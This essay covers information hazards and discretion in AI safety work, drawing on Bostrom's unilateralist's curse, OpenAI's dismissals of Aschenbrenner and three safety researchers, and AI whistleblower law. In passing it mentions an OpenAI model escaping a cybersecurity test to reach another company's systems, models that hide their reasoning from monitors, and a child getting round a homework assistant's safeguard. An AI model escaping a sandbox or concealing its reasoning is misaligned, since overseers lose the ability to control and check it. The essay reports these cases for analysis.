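# Discretion with Hazardous and Confidential Information as a Requirement for Sensitive AI Work

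## What information hazards are and why discretion matters in AI safety work

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Most of its work happens in the open, in papers, talks and public argument, but some of it cannot. Someone who tests an unreleased model may learn that the model can break into common software. Someone who studies how models reason may find a way to make them reason better. And nearly everyone employed at an AI company knows things that its competitors would like to know. Such work calls for discretion, which means judging well what to share, with whom, when and through which channel. That includes judging when to speak up, so a person who never shares anything also lacks discretion.

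The risk in such facts is usually called an "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defined it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Michael Aird's *What are information hazards?*, a summary of Bostrom's paper written for the research group Convergence Analysis, explains that the harm doesn't have to be certain. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technique creates a hazard even if the technique later proves safe. Aird also warned against applying the term too broadly, such as to all biological research. A fact can carry a real risk of harm and still be worth publishing because the benefits are larger.

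Bostrom lists more than thirty kinds of information hazard, but only a few matter here. A data hazard is specific data that could be used to do harm, such as a blueprint for a bomb or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that could help a well-prepared person do harm, even without such detail. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous fact that was already public but little noticed. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who singles out the potent ones has done part of the searching.

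### The kinds that AI safety staff meet

A capability insight is knowledge that would help someone build a more capable AI system. As a harmless, invented example, suppose a team finds that sorting its training documents by length cuts the cost of training by a third. A competitor who heard that one sentence could use the discovery without the team's code or data. Sometimes competitors don't need even that much detail because, as Bostrom noted, merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a recent case in which OpenAI, by its own account, started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

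According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), progress in safety can advance capabilities, either because the two are correlated or because someone repurposes the safety method. Publishing a warning can also speed up a rival's work. In Ding's mathematical model, a laboratory holds verified evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. If it publishes, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival also infers that the laboratory is probably ahead, and may speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable lead lose most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, and the rival takes this into account when it reads a warning. As a result, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also, up to a point, raises the chance that each one prompts the rival to speed up. Adding a narrower confidential channel alongside the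 public one can reduce how much the rival speeds up per public warning. The model describes idealised firms, and Ding grants that one cannot tell from the public record whether Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, changed OpenAI's schedule.

The most familiar information hazards are findings useful for a biological or cyber attack. Suppose an evaluator watching a model at work learns that the booking software of a chain of dental clinics accepts a blank password. Until the maker fixes it, anyone who hears of the flaw can log in. The hazard here is a specific detail, but merely drawing attention to a threat can also do damage. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme.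 This complicates the work of safety staff, who routinely rank threats by severity. Demonstrating a threat may add to the information hazard, so *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible toward an actual biological hazard.

Evidence that a safeguard is weak can also be hazardous. Suppose a tester discovers that a homework assistant, which should withhold answers from children, gives them away when a child asks for a quiz with the solutions attached. Parents have a good claim to know that the safeguard fails, but a report of the failure would also show children how to get round it. The same tension exists with serious capabilities, and it applies to testing methods as well as results. Governments have set up AI safety institutes to examine models, and *Which Information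 should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers whether those institutes should exchange their complete evaluation methods. More of them could then run tests, but a leak would help malicious people draw out the capabilities that the tests look for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a similar warning about methods for eliciting more dangerous behaviour from a system.

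The last category is company secrets, such as the launch date of that homework assistant or the number of chips its maker has ordered. Bostrom classes these under intellectual property hazards, the risk that another firm obtains a company's property and weakens its competitive position. That harms the company, but it may not harm the rest of the world.

### Hazardous facts and confidential facts

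Bostrom's definition of an information hazard counts harm to anyone, so even a fugitive faces one when the police learn his address. That is too broad for judging safety staff because it fails to separate two duties. A researcher has one duty to everyone a fact could hurt and another to the employer who shared a fact in confidence.

Either duty can exist without the other. A product's launch date may be confidential even though nobody outside the company would be harmed by hearing it. A student who has made no promise of confidentiality might work out from public papers how to combine two known techniques into something dangerous, and still ought to think before posting it. An unfixed flaw that a company's own testers found in its model is both hazardous and confidential.

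An employer can release its staff from confidentiality, but that does not make hazardous information safe to share. Whistleblowing (disclosing confidential information to expose danger or wrongdoing) can be right because exposing these things may matter more than keeping a promise to an employer. A company also has an incentive to describe an embarrassing finding as hazardous. *Anonymous answers*, a collection of eleven replies from biosecurity specialists by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a similar example involving states. One specialist remarked that people usually avoid accusing countries of running bioweapons programmes because they want to work with those countries later, not because the information is dangerous.

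*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) names both reasons for withholding material and proposes a single disclosure scheme with four levels to cover them. At one level, researchers share model weights, prompts or test records only with vetted people who want to replicate the study. At another, they register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. The scheme is based on practice in the drug industry, where companies keep their synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Registration seems the better of the two options because it lets outsiders know that something has been withheld, so they can ask about it. But it depends on someone checking the stated reason, since researchers could otherwise present a trade secret as a public danger.

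### Two questions about a piece of information

Nobody can weigh every sentence this way. Aird, again writing for Convergence Analysis, suggested a filter of two questions. The first is how potent the information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. The second is how much difference one more disclosure would make, given how many people already know the information or will soon find it out.

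What someone ate for breakfast is not potent, so there is no need to ask whether it is rare. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent, but everybody knows it, so hiding it would achieve nothing and effort is better spent on controlling the materials. A new way to engineer a virus is both potent and rare, so whoever holds it should stop and think before sharing it. They could still publish part of the finding, tell only the people who could build a defence, wait, or ask a few trusted colleagues first. By this test, the quiz trick can go into a public report right away, but the blank password should go only to the maker of the software for a while.

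Potency is usually easier to judge than the difference made by one more disclosure, which depends on who receives the information. Lewis and colleagues observe that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, an easily discovered hazard can be shared fairly freely, since they probably know it or soon will. If the likely misusers are many and unskilled, publicising the same fact is risky, because many of them could not have found it themselves. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece matters more when it is the hardest to find and less while many other pieces are still missing. A researcher who reasons "this is all in the literature anyway" has therefore answered a cruder question than the one Aird asked, and has ignored attention hazards.

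Experts disagree about how large those hazards are. One of the eleven specialists in *Anonymous answers* argued that an adversary able to exploit modern biotechnology can surely read the relevant papers, and that a hint is little use to anyone without the skill. Another worried most about attention hazards, and recalled that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. No participant offered data, and one said there were no good numbers on how hard malicious people try.

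### The unilateralist's curse

Often many people know the same hazardous fact, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is riskier than it seems. In one of its examples, an imaginary group of vaccine researchers accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

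Nobody in the story is selfish or even especially rash. Each person in the model estimates the value of an action with some random error, as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. The average estimate may be excellent. But the action happens as soon as a single person favours it, so the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of wrongly judging a harmful release to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

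$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an initiative is moderately bad, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of misjudging it as good. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake rises to about 50%.

Careful professionals should do much better than 16%. Suppose that 50 people at a company know a fact that should stay private, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that it gets out is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If the error rate is 1%, the chance falls to about 40%. If the rate stays at 2% but only 5 people know, it is about 10%. Halving the number of people to 25 reduces the risk about as much as halving the error rate. This is the reasoning behind need-to-know rules, which limit people to the sensitive information their task requires.

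The formula assumes that errors are independent, but colleagues read the same briefings and hear the same rumour that a secret is already out, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That makes it less likely that at least one of them will release the secret. In the extreme case, where all fifty would make the same mistake or none would, the chance of release is 2%, the same as for one person.

For hiring, the way risk is distributed among people matters more than their average error rate. Suppose that 49 of the 50 people have a 1% chance of releasing the fact and the last has a 51% chance. The average is still 2%, but the chance of release is now about 70%. Removing that one person from the project lowers it to about 39%, whereas removing someone from a group in which everyone has a 2% chance lowers it only from 64% to 63%. Choosing staff for discretion can therefore reduce the risk greatly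 if indiscretion is concentrated in a few people. If everyone is about equally fallible, selection does little and it makes more sense to tell fewer people. The model doesn't show which of these cases describes an AI company.

All of this assumes that the fact should stay private. If a company is hiding a danger and each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of exposing it, the public has a 64% chance of finding out, and a higher chance would be better. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that when an action is good, it hardly matters if a few people are too timid, since somebody will probably take it. The curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action, so an organisation that gives everyone a veto to guard against leaks replaces one problem with the other. If publication needs the consent of 50 reviewers, each with a 2% chance of wrongly objecting, a useful finding has a 64% chance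 of being blocked.

Withholding information that should be shared also does harm. In 2013 a research team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. With the journal's agreement, the team kept the toxin's genetic sequence out of public databases. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also kept other laboratories from working on a treatment. It delayed the correction of an error too, because when some of those laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

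Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity for people who can each act alone, under which each becomes less ready to act until the group as a whole is no more likely to act than it should be. One way to do this is to estimate what the action would be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined. In one version of their model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two people using this method should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects people who ignore their own fallibility and is not inevitable in groups. Most people cannot do these calculations, so a simpler remedy is to talk to the others, or to accept the group's decision while still disagreeing with it, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action,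 defy in thought". Talking is harder when the disputed action is a disclosure, because explaining the problem to more people already discloses it.

### Discretion as a condition of fitness

Some AI organisations have written policies on what their staff may share, and such rules can reduce mistakes. The argument for also choosing people for their discretion starts from the fact that disclosure cannot be undone. A team can rerun a bad experiment or roll back faulty code, but no one can make a reader forget. Trying to suppress information often makes things worse, as Bostrom illustrates with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. One disclosure is also enough, even if most people would have held back. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the horsepox genome, which one team synthesised and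 published, so it no longer mattered that other researchers might have refrained. Employers normally tolerate a first mistake and correct the person who made it, but this works poorly when that mistake may do all the harm.

Supervision is also weak, because a supervisor is seldom present when people share information at dinner, in a reply to a friend, or after someone at a conference has said something slightly wrong. The motives are ordinary, such as wanting to look smarter or more important. One specialist in *Anonymous answers* advised never sharing information for that reason, and described a private check to make before sharing: does sharing serve a purpose, can this listener act on the information, and is this listener discreet? If any answer is no, the specialist thinks hard about whether to share at all and often consults trusted colleagues. Rules cannot replace that check, because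 no list of forbidden topics covers every hazard. Lewis and colleagues found no clear line in biology between safe and hazardous facts, and there is little reason to expect a clearer one in AI.

Discretion also affects who is given access to sensitive information, which makes it a requirement of the work and not merely a virtue. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the general lessons of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish observe that for some ideas, telling one key researcher captures almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk. Both approaches depend on trustworthy recipients. Even an able researcher cannot check details that nobody trusts them with, and one bad leak may stop people from sharing with their colleagues too. Another of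 the eleven specialists thought the field far too secretive and was generally unimpressed by the secrets people passed on, but kept them to remain cooperative and trustworthy.

Published career advice supports this argument only in part. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* treats the danger mainly as a beginner's error, in which a newcomer who wants to raise the alarm about a threat does not realise which details are sensitive. It advises newcomers to work for an established organisation first, generally for one to three years before leading anything high-stakes, to run plans past informed people, and to drop a project if a significant minority of them expect it to do serious harm. This treats discretion as something people learn from colleagues. The organisation's career review *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* says that policy staff may need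 to obtain and keep a security clearance, a government's permission to see classified material, but does not list discretion among the traits of a good candidate. 80,000 Hours' 2026 advice on AI jobs in government also mentions clearances, along with social skills and clear writing.

There may be good reason for the reticence, because a test of discretion can easily become a test of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem for their own principle, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with the same clearance presumably thought the papers should stay secret, and Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had deferred to that majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that the imagined vote could include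 outsiders, who might have backed the leak. They concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Their reply about outsiders also helps less than it seems to, because someone holding a secret cannot poll the public about it and has to guess how outsiders would vote.

Secrecy also protects the people who administer it from scrutiny. The specialist who kept secrets without admiring secrecy said that a few people in biosecurity had used information hazards to gain a great deal of influence. The specialist added that their error rate on checkable subjects was too high to justify such trust, and that nobody could find the mistakes in their threat models without seeing the models. Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", wrote that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that the best response to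 an information hazard is often to do nothing. A hiring rule that screens out talkative people could easily exclude the person who would have noticed a mistake and said so. It may also deter the wrong people, since 80,000 Hours expects its warnings to have the most effect on cautious readers, who need them least.

Defining discretion to include speaking up answers part of this objection, but leaves the problem of who judges it. That is usually the employer, which sees at once when someone leaks a company secret but may never learn that someone failed to raise an alarm when they should have. Left to itself, such an employer will tend to judge discretion by how well people keep confidences.

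## OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. The news site The Information broke the story, naming them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov and reporting that it was unclear what they had leaked. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the company's safety team. No specific allegation against him has become public, so outsiders cannot judge his case.

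Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. In June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, he told his side in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from that interview.

### The memo and the document

Aschenbrenner told Patel that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was much too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its key algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed them about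 security. Human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He says someone there also told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

It is uncertain which incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, connects the memo with a breach in early 2023, when a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from staff discussions of its technology. Executives told employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual. But OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said in a statement quoted by CryptoSlate that the company had told the board about that breach before Aschenbrenner joined. A footnote to Patel's transcript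 also retracts an earlier link at this point in the interview because it led to the wrong incident.

The alleged leak concerned a different document. A couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment project in 2023, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can. He shared the document with three outside researchers for comments. He says he first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. He left in a link to some internal slides, but the researchers couldn't open it.

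In spring 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner. He says the questions covered his views on AGI and on government involvement in it, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding that the board resign. The company searched his files, found the brainstorming document and fired him. He says that when he asked which part of it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line that gave 2027–2028 as the planning date for AGI and mentioned a lack of timelines for preparedness.

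Aschenbrenner said OpenAI also made some lesser charges. It called him unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and it objected that he had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. The company offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused.

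The two sides give different accounts of the memo's role in the firing, though they could both be literally true. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that he was getting "a firing and not a warning" because of the earlier warning over the memo. Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated his security concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". A company can punish a leak more severely because the employee has already been warned, and still maintain that it never punished him for raising a concern. But if the earlier warning was for telling the board, the next employee with a security concern would have little reason to care about that distinction.

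### Was it a leak?

Whether the sharing was indiscreet depends on what the document contained, who received it and what OpenAI normally allowed.

It is hard to see how anyone could have used the disputed line to do harm. In 2023, OpenAI publicly announced a four-year horizon for superalignment, which points to 2027, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports Aschenbrenner's argument that the date was therefore already public. However, a deadline for solving a research problem is not the same as a date by which the company plans for AGI, and the remark about having no timelines for preparedness could have embarrassed OpenAI. If sharing the line broke a rule, the rule was about confidentiality, not hazardous information.

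The deleted reference to a computing cluster counts in Aschenbrenner's favour, since it suggests that he could tell a company secret from a general idea. But only he has described the deletion, and the document is not public. In a statement to the Times, OpenAI disputed "many of the claims" he had made about its work but did not address the document. Aschenbrenner is therefore the only source for the central point, that the line about 2027–2028 was the most sensitive thing OpenAI could find in it.

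Even less is public about the three researchers. Aschenbrenner did not say who they were, where they worked, or whether they had promised to keep the document to themselves. Asking outside experts to comment on safety ideas is a good reason to share a document, but it doesn't show that these experts were discreet. His failure to remember them counts slightly against him, because anyone who sends a draft outside a company should be able to say later who has it. He replied that the document was more than six months old and that the company could look up the recipients because he had shared it openly from his work account.

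The board members are an easier case because overseeing the company is their job, and they need to hear warnings about stolen model weights. Patel said the best defence he could think of for OpenAI was that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command, but he found it odd to treat the board as an adversary. Aschenbrenner said he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers "all the time" and that a few dozen former colleagues had been astonished by his dismissal. He chose which colleagues to speak to, and their reaction is public only through his account. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in a June 2024 post that the company had an unwritten rule: staff could worry about AGI publicly and freely, provided that they did not share confidential information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced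 the post in *OpenAI #8*. The rule doesn't settle the matter, because Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagreed about whether the line was confidential. Managers can also tolerate a practice that breaks a written rule, then enforce the rule when they want to dismiss someone.

Mowshowitz argued that if this was the worst thing a search of all Aschenbrenner's communications turned up, he had been far more careful than the typical employee of an AI company, but stressed that this was only one side of the story. Within that limit the argument is sound, and it makes a dismissal for leaking weak evidence that someone is indiscreet. A later employer would need to know what the person shared and with whom. The question hardly came up for Aschenbrenner, who published a widely read manifesto about AI two months after the firing and then built a hedge fund on its ideas (Fortune, 2025).

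### The "Right to Warn" letter

In the week of the interview, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and all four who were still there signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had resigned in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. The company had asked him to promise in writing never to criticise it, or lose equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of that equity at nearly $2 million. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

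The signers argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, since it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity or other vested benefits.
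2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns about risk with any of these bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

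In the last principle, the signers accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. If none exists, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

Under the letter, trade secrets should stay inside the company, but confidential information about risks may be made public as a last resort. This works well when the two are separate. An employee can report that a company skipped a safety test without revealing how it trains its models. But suppose a new training method makes a model better at hiding its reasoning. The method is both the company's most valuable secret and the source of the danger. The third principle would keep it private, the fourth might allow its release, and the letter has no rule for choosing between them. It also has no separate rule for information hazards. A tester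 who finds that a model gives useful help with a pathogen could warn the public of the danger and give the prompts only to a regulator, but the tester would have to choose to do this.

Achiam attacked the fourth principle for this reason. He supported whistleblower protection in general but thought that disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous", and that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit. He would have preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. He also feared that companies would stop tolerating public warnings from employees they could no longer trust with secrets. His claim that staff could disclose whatever they judged fit is too strong for a company with a working anonymous channel, because staff would have to try that channel first. It is about right for a company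 without one, where the employee alone would decide.

Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signers, agreed that the fourth principle was "asking a lot" and considered keeping the rule against disclosure instead. Someone facing a grave enough danger would break the rule and accept the consequences, and others could decide afterwards whether to be lenient. That would discourage frivolous leaks, but it would also silence people who are right about a danger and can't afford to lose their jobs.

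Aschenbrenner's memo easily fits the letter's second and third principles, since he took a concern about risk to the board. The brainstorming document fits less well because he sent it out to get feedback on his ideas, not to warn anyone, and a right to warn does not obviously cover that.

### What the law protects

California has since written some of these ideas into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates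 to the person who made the report and, in most cases, inform their officers and directors of reports every quarter.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a foreseeable 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, while in New York a significant danger to one person can be enough. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide. Other employees have protection only when they report a breach of the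 law, including SB 53's transparency rules, and contractors have none.

An employee in California therefore has to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened and guess whether the law covers their job. The law makes this easier by requiring only "reasonable cause to believe", not proof. But covered employees can use the internal channel if they report in good faith, and LawAI warns that those who do so without reasonable cause could lose their anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliates.

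Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would have found this hard to prove in Aschenbrenner's case if someone there did say that the memo turned a warning into a firing. The law took effect after his dismissal, though it was in force when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. It might not have covered his memo anyway, because its threshold is fifty deaths and weak security would lead to deaths only indirectly.

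The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that this protection covers breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, only from 2 August 2026. Until then, people reporting such breaches had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also fell under older rules on subjects such as product safety or privacy. The EU's AI Office runs an encrypted reporting tool and must normally say within three months what it has done about a report. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the tool lets people answer the office's follow-up questions anonymously.

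Here the employee has to recognise a breach, but doesn't have to estimate how many people might die. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks, so ignoring a serious danger may well be a breach. It is much less clear whether a company is in breach if it has assessed the danger, documented it and decided to accept it.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It would cover contractors and former staff as well as current employees. They could report a violation of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or any security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Reports could go to regulators,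 law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company with authority to act. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have long applied the phrase "substantial and specific" to government employees without requiring a catastrophe. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

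The bill had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. The defence bill was still under discussion in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees of both chambers. Three members of the House introduced a separate bill that month, which Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would protect people who expose wrongdoing at any company, presumably including most AI companies, that falls under the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

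The problem raised in Aschenbrenner's memo fits Grassley's definition of a security lapse almost exactly. The bill would clearly protect sending the memo to a regulator or a member of Congress. It would probably also protect sending it to the board, although the bill refers to individuals "working for the employer" and a company could argue that outside directors do not. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects going to the press or sharing a document, such as the brainstorming document, with outside researchers, however harmless its contents. Neither specifies how much technical detail a report should include, so an employee warning a regulator about a dangerous capability must still decide whether to describe how to bring it out.

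## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. As with Aschenbrenner, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they denied it. But Korbak's and Balesni's jobs required them to talk to people outside the company, whereas Aschenbrenner had sent a document to outsiders on his own initiative.

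Some of those people were there because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate it independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and a second group, Redwood Research, had six days of access, and that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

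### The statements of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report, on 1 October, that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes another statement from that day, in which the company said they had acted "outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not identify the organisation or the information. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which presumably means how its computer systems fit together.

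The researchers did not comment at first. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, who works on American law and policy at LawAI, declined to take a side because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He added that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

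On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's Astra model. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They said OpenAI had never raised the rumour with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. The letter ends with recommendations, including that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

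OpenAI replied on X the next day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report, adds that OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust". The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

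OpenAI alleges a pattern of violations that goes well beyond the researchers' letter, which admits only that one email was opened by accident. If OpenAI is right, the letter omits most of what happened. But Forlini points out that OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many violations it counted, which of the three researchers committed them, or whether anyone was warned first. Companies ordinarily have reasons to say little about former employees, and describing leaked information in public can spread it further. Still, Aschenbrenner could point to the line that he said OpenAI objected to, while in this case neither side has described any information that changed hands.

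### Three different accounts

The joint announcement gives the impression that all three did the same thing. Their own accounts describe three separate situations.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. He says he received no further details, and without them the charge could refer to mistakes of very different seriousness. He might have told METR something it was not supposed to know, shared permissible information before a manager had approved it, or used a channel the company considered insecure.

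His reply is a good answer to the suggestion that he should not have been talking to METR, but not to the suggestion that he told it too much. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside organization can still reveal too much to it. Korbak and colleagues write that he "made every effort" to act within OpenAI's policies at the time, while the company was still developing its policies for an unprecedented investigation. He could therefore have made an honest mistake. In November OpenAI chose METR for further sensitive work, which suggests that it had not lost confidence in METR. If the complaint was about METR at all, it was probably about something specific that Korbak said or did.

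Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check for signs of bad behaviour. Companies could lose this check if they adopt designs whose reasoning nobody can read, but a company that avoids those designs alone may fall behind its rivals. Any agreement to avoid them therefore requires a lot of talking to outsiders. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.

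If that account is complete, he showed good discretion. He had a purpose for sharing, consulted people who knew more about the company's interests, and cut what the recipients did not need. But the public has only the researchers' word for the removals, just as it has only Aschenbrenner's word for his. A manager might also dispute their judgment of which details were sensitive. Anyone who reads a proposal that companies should jointly give up some technique learns that somebody is considering it, even if the proposal contains no technical detail. And the letter refers to an "understanding" that senior people supported the work, which is weaker than permission to send a particular document. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", but OpenAI denies this.

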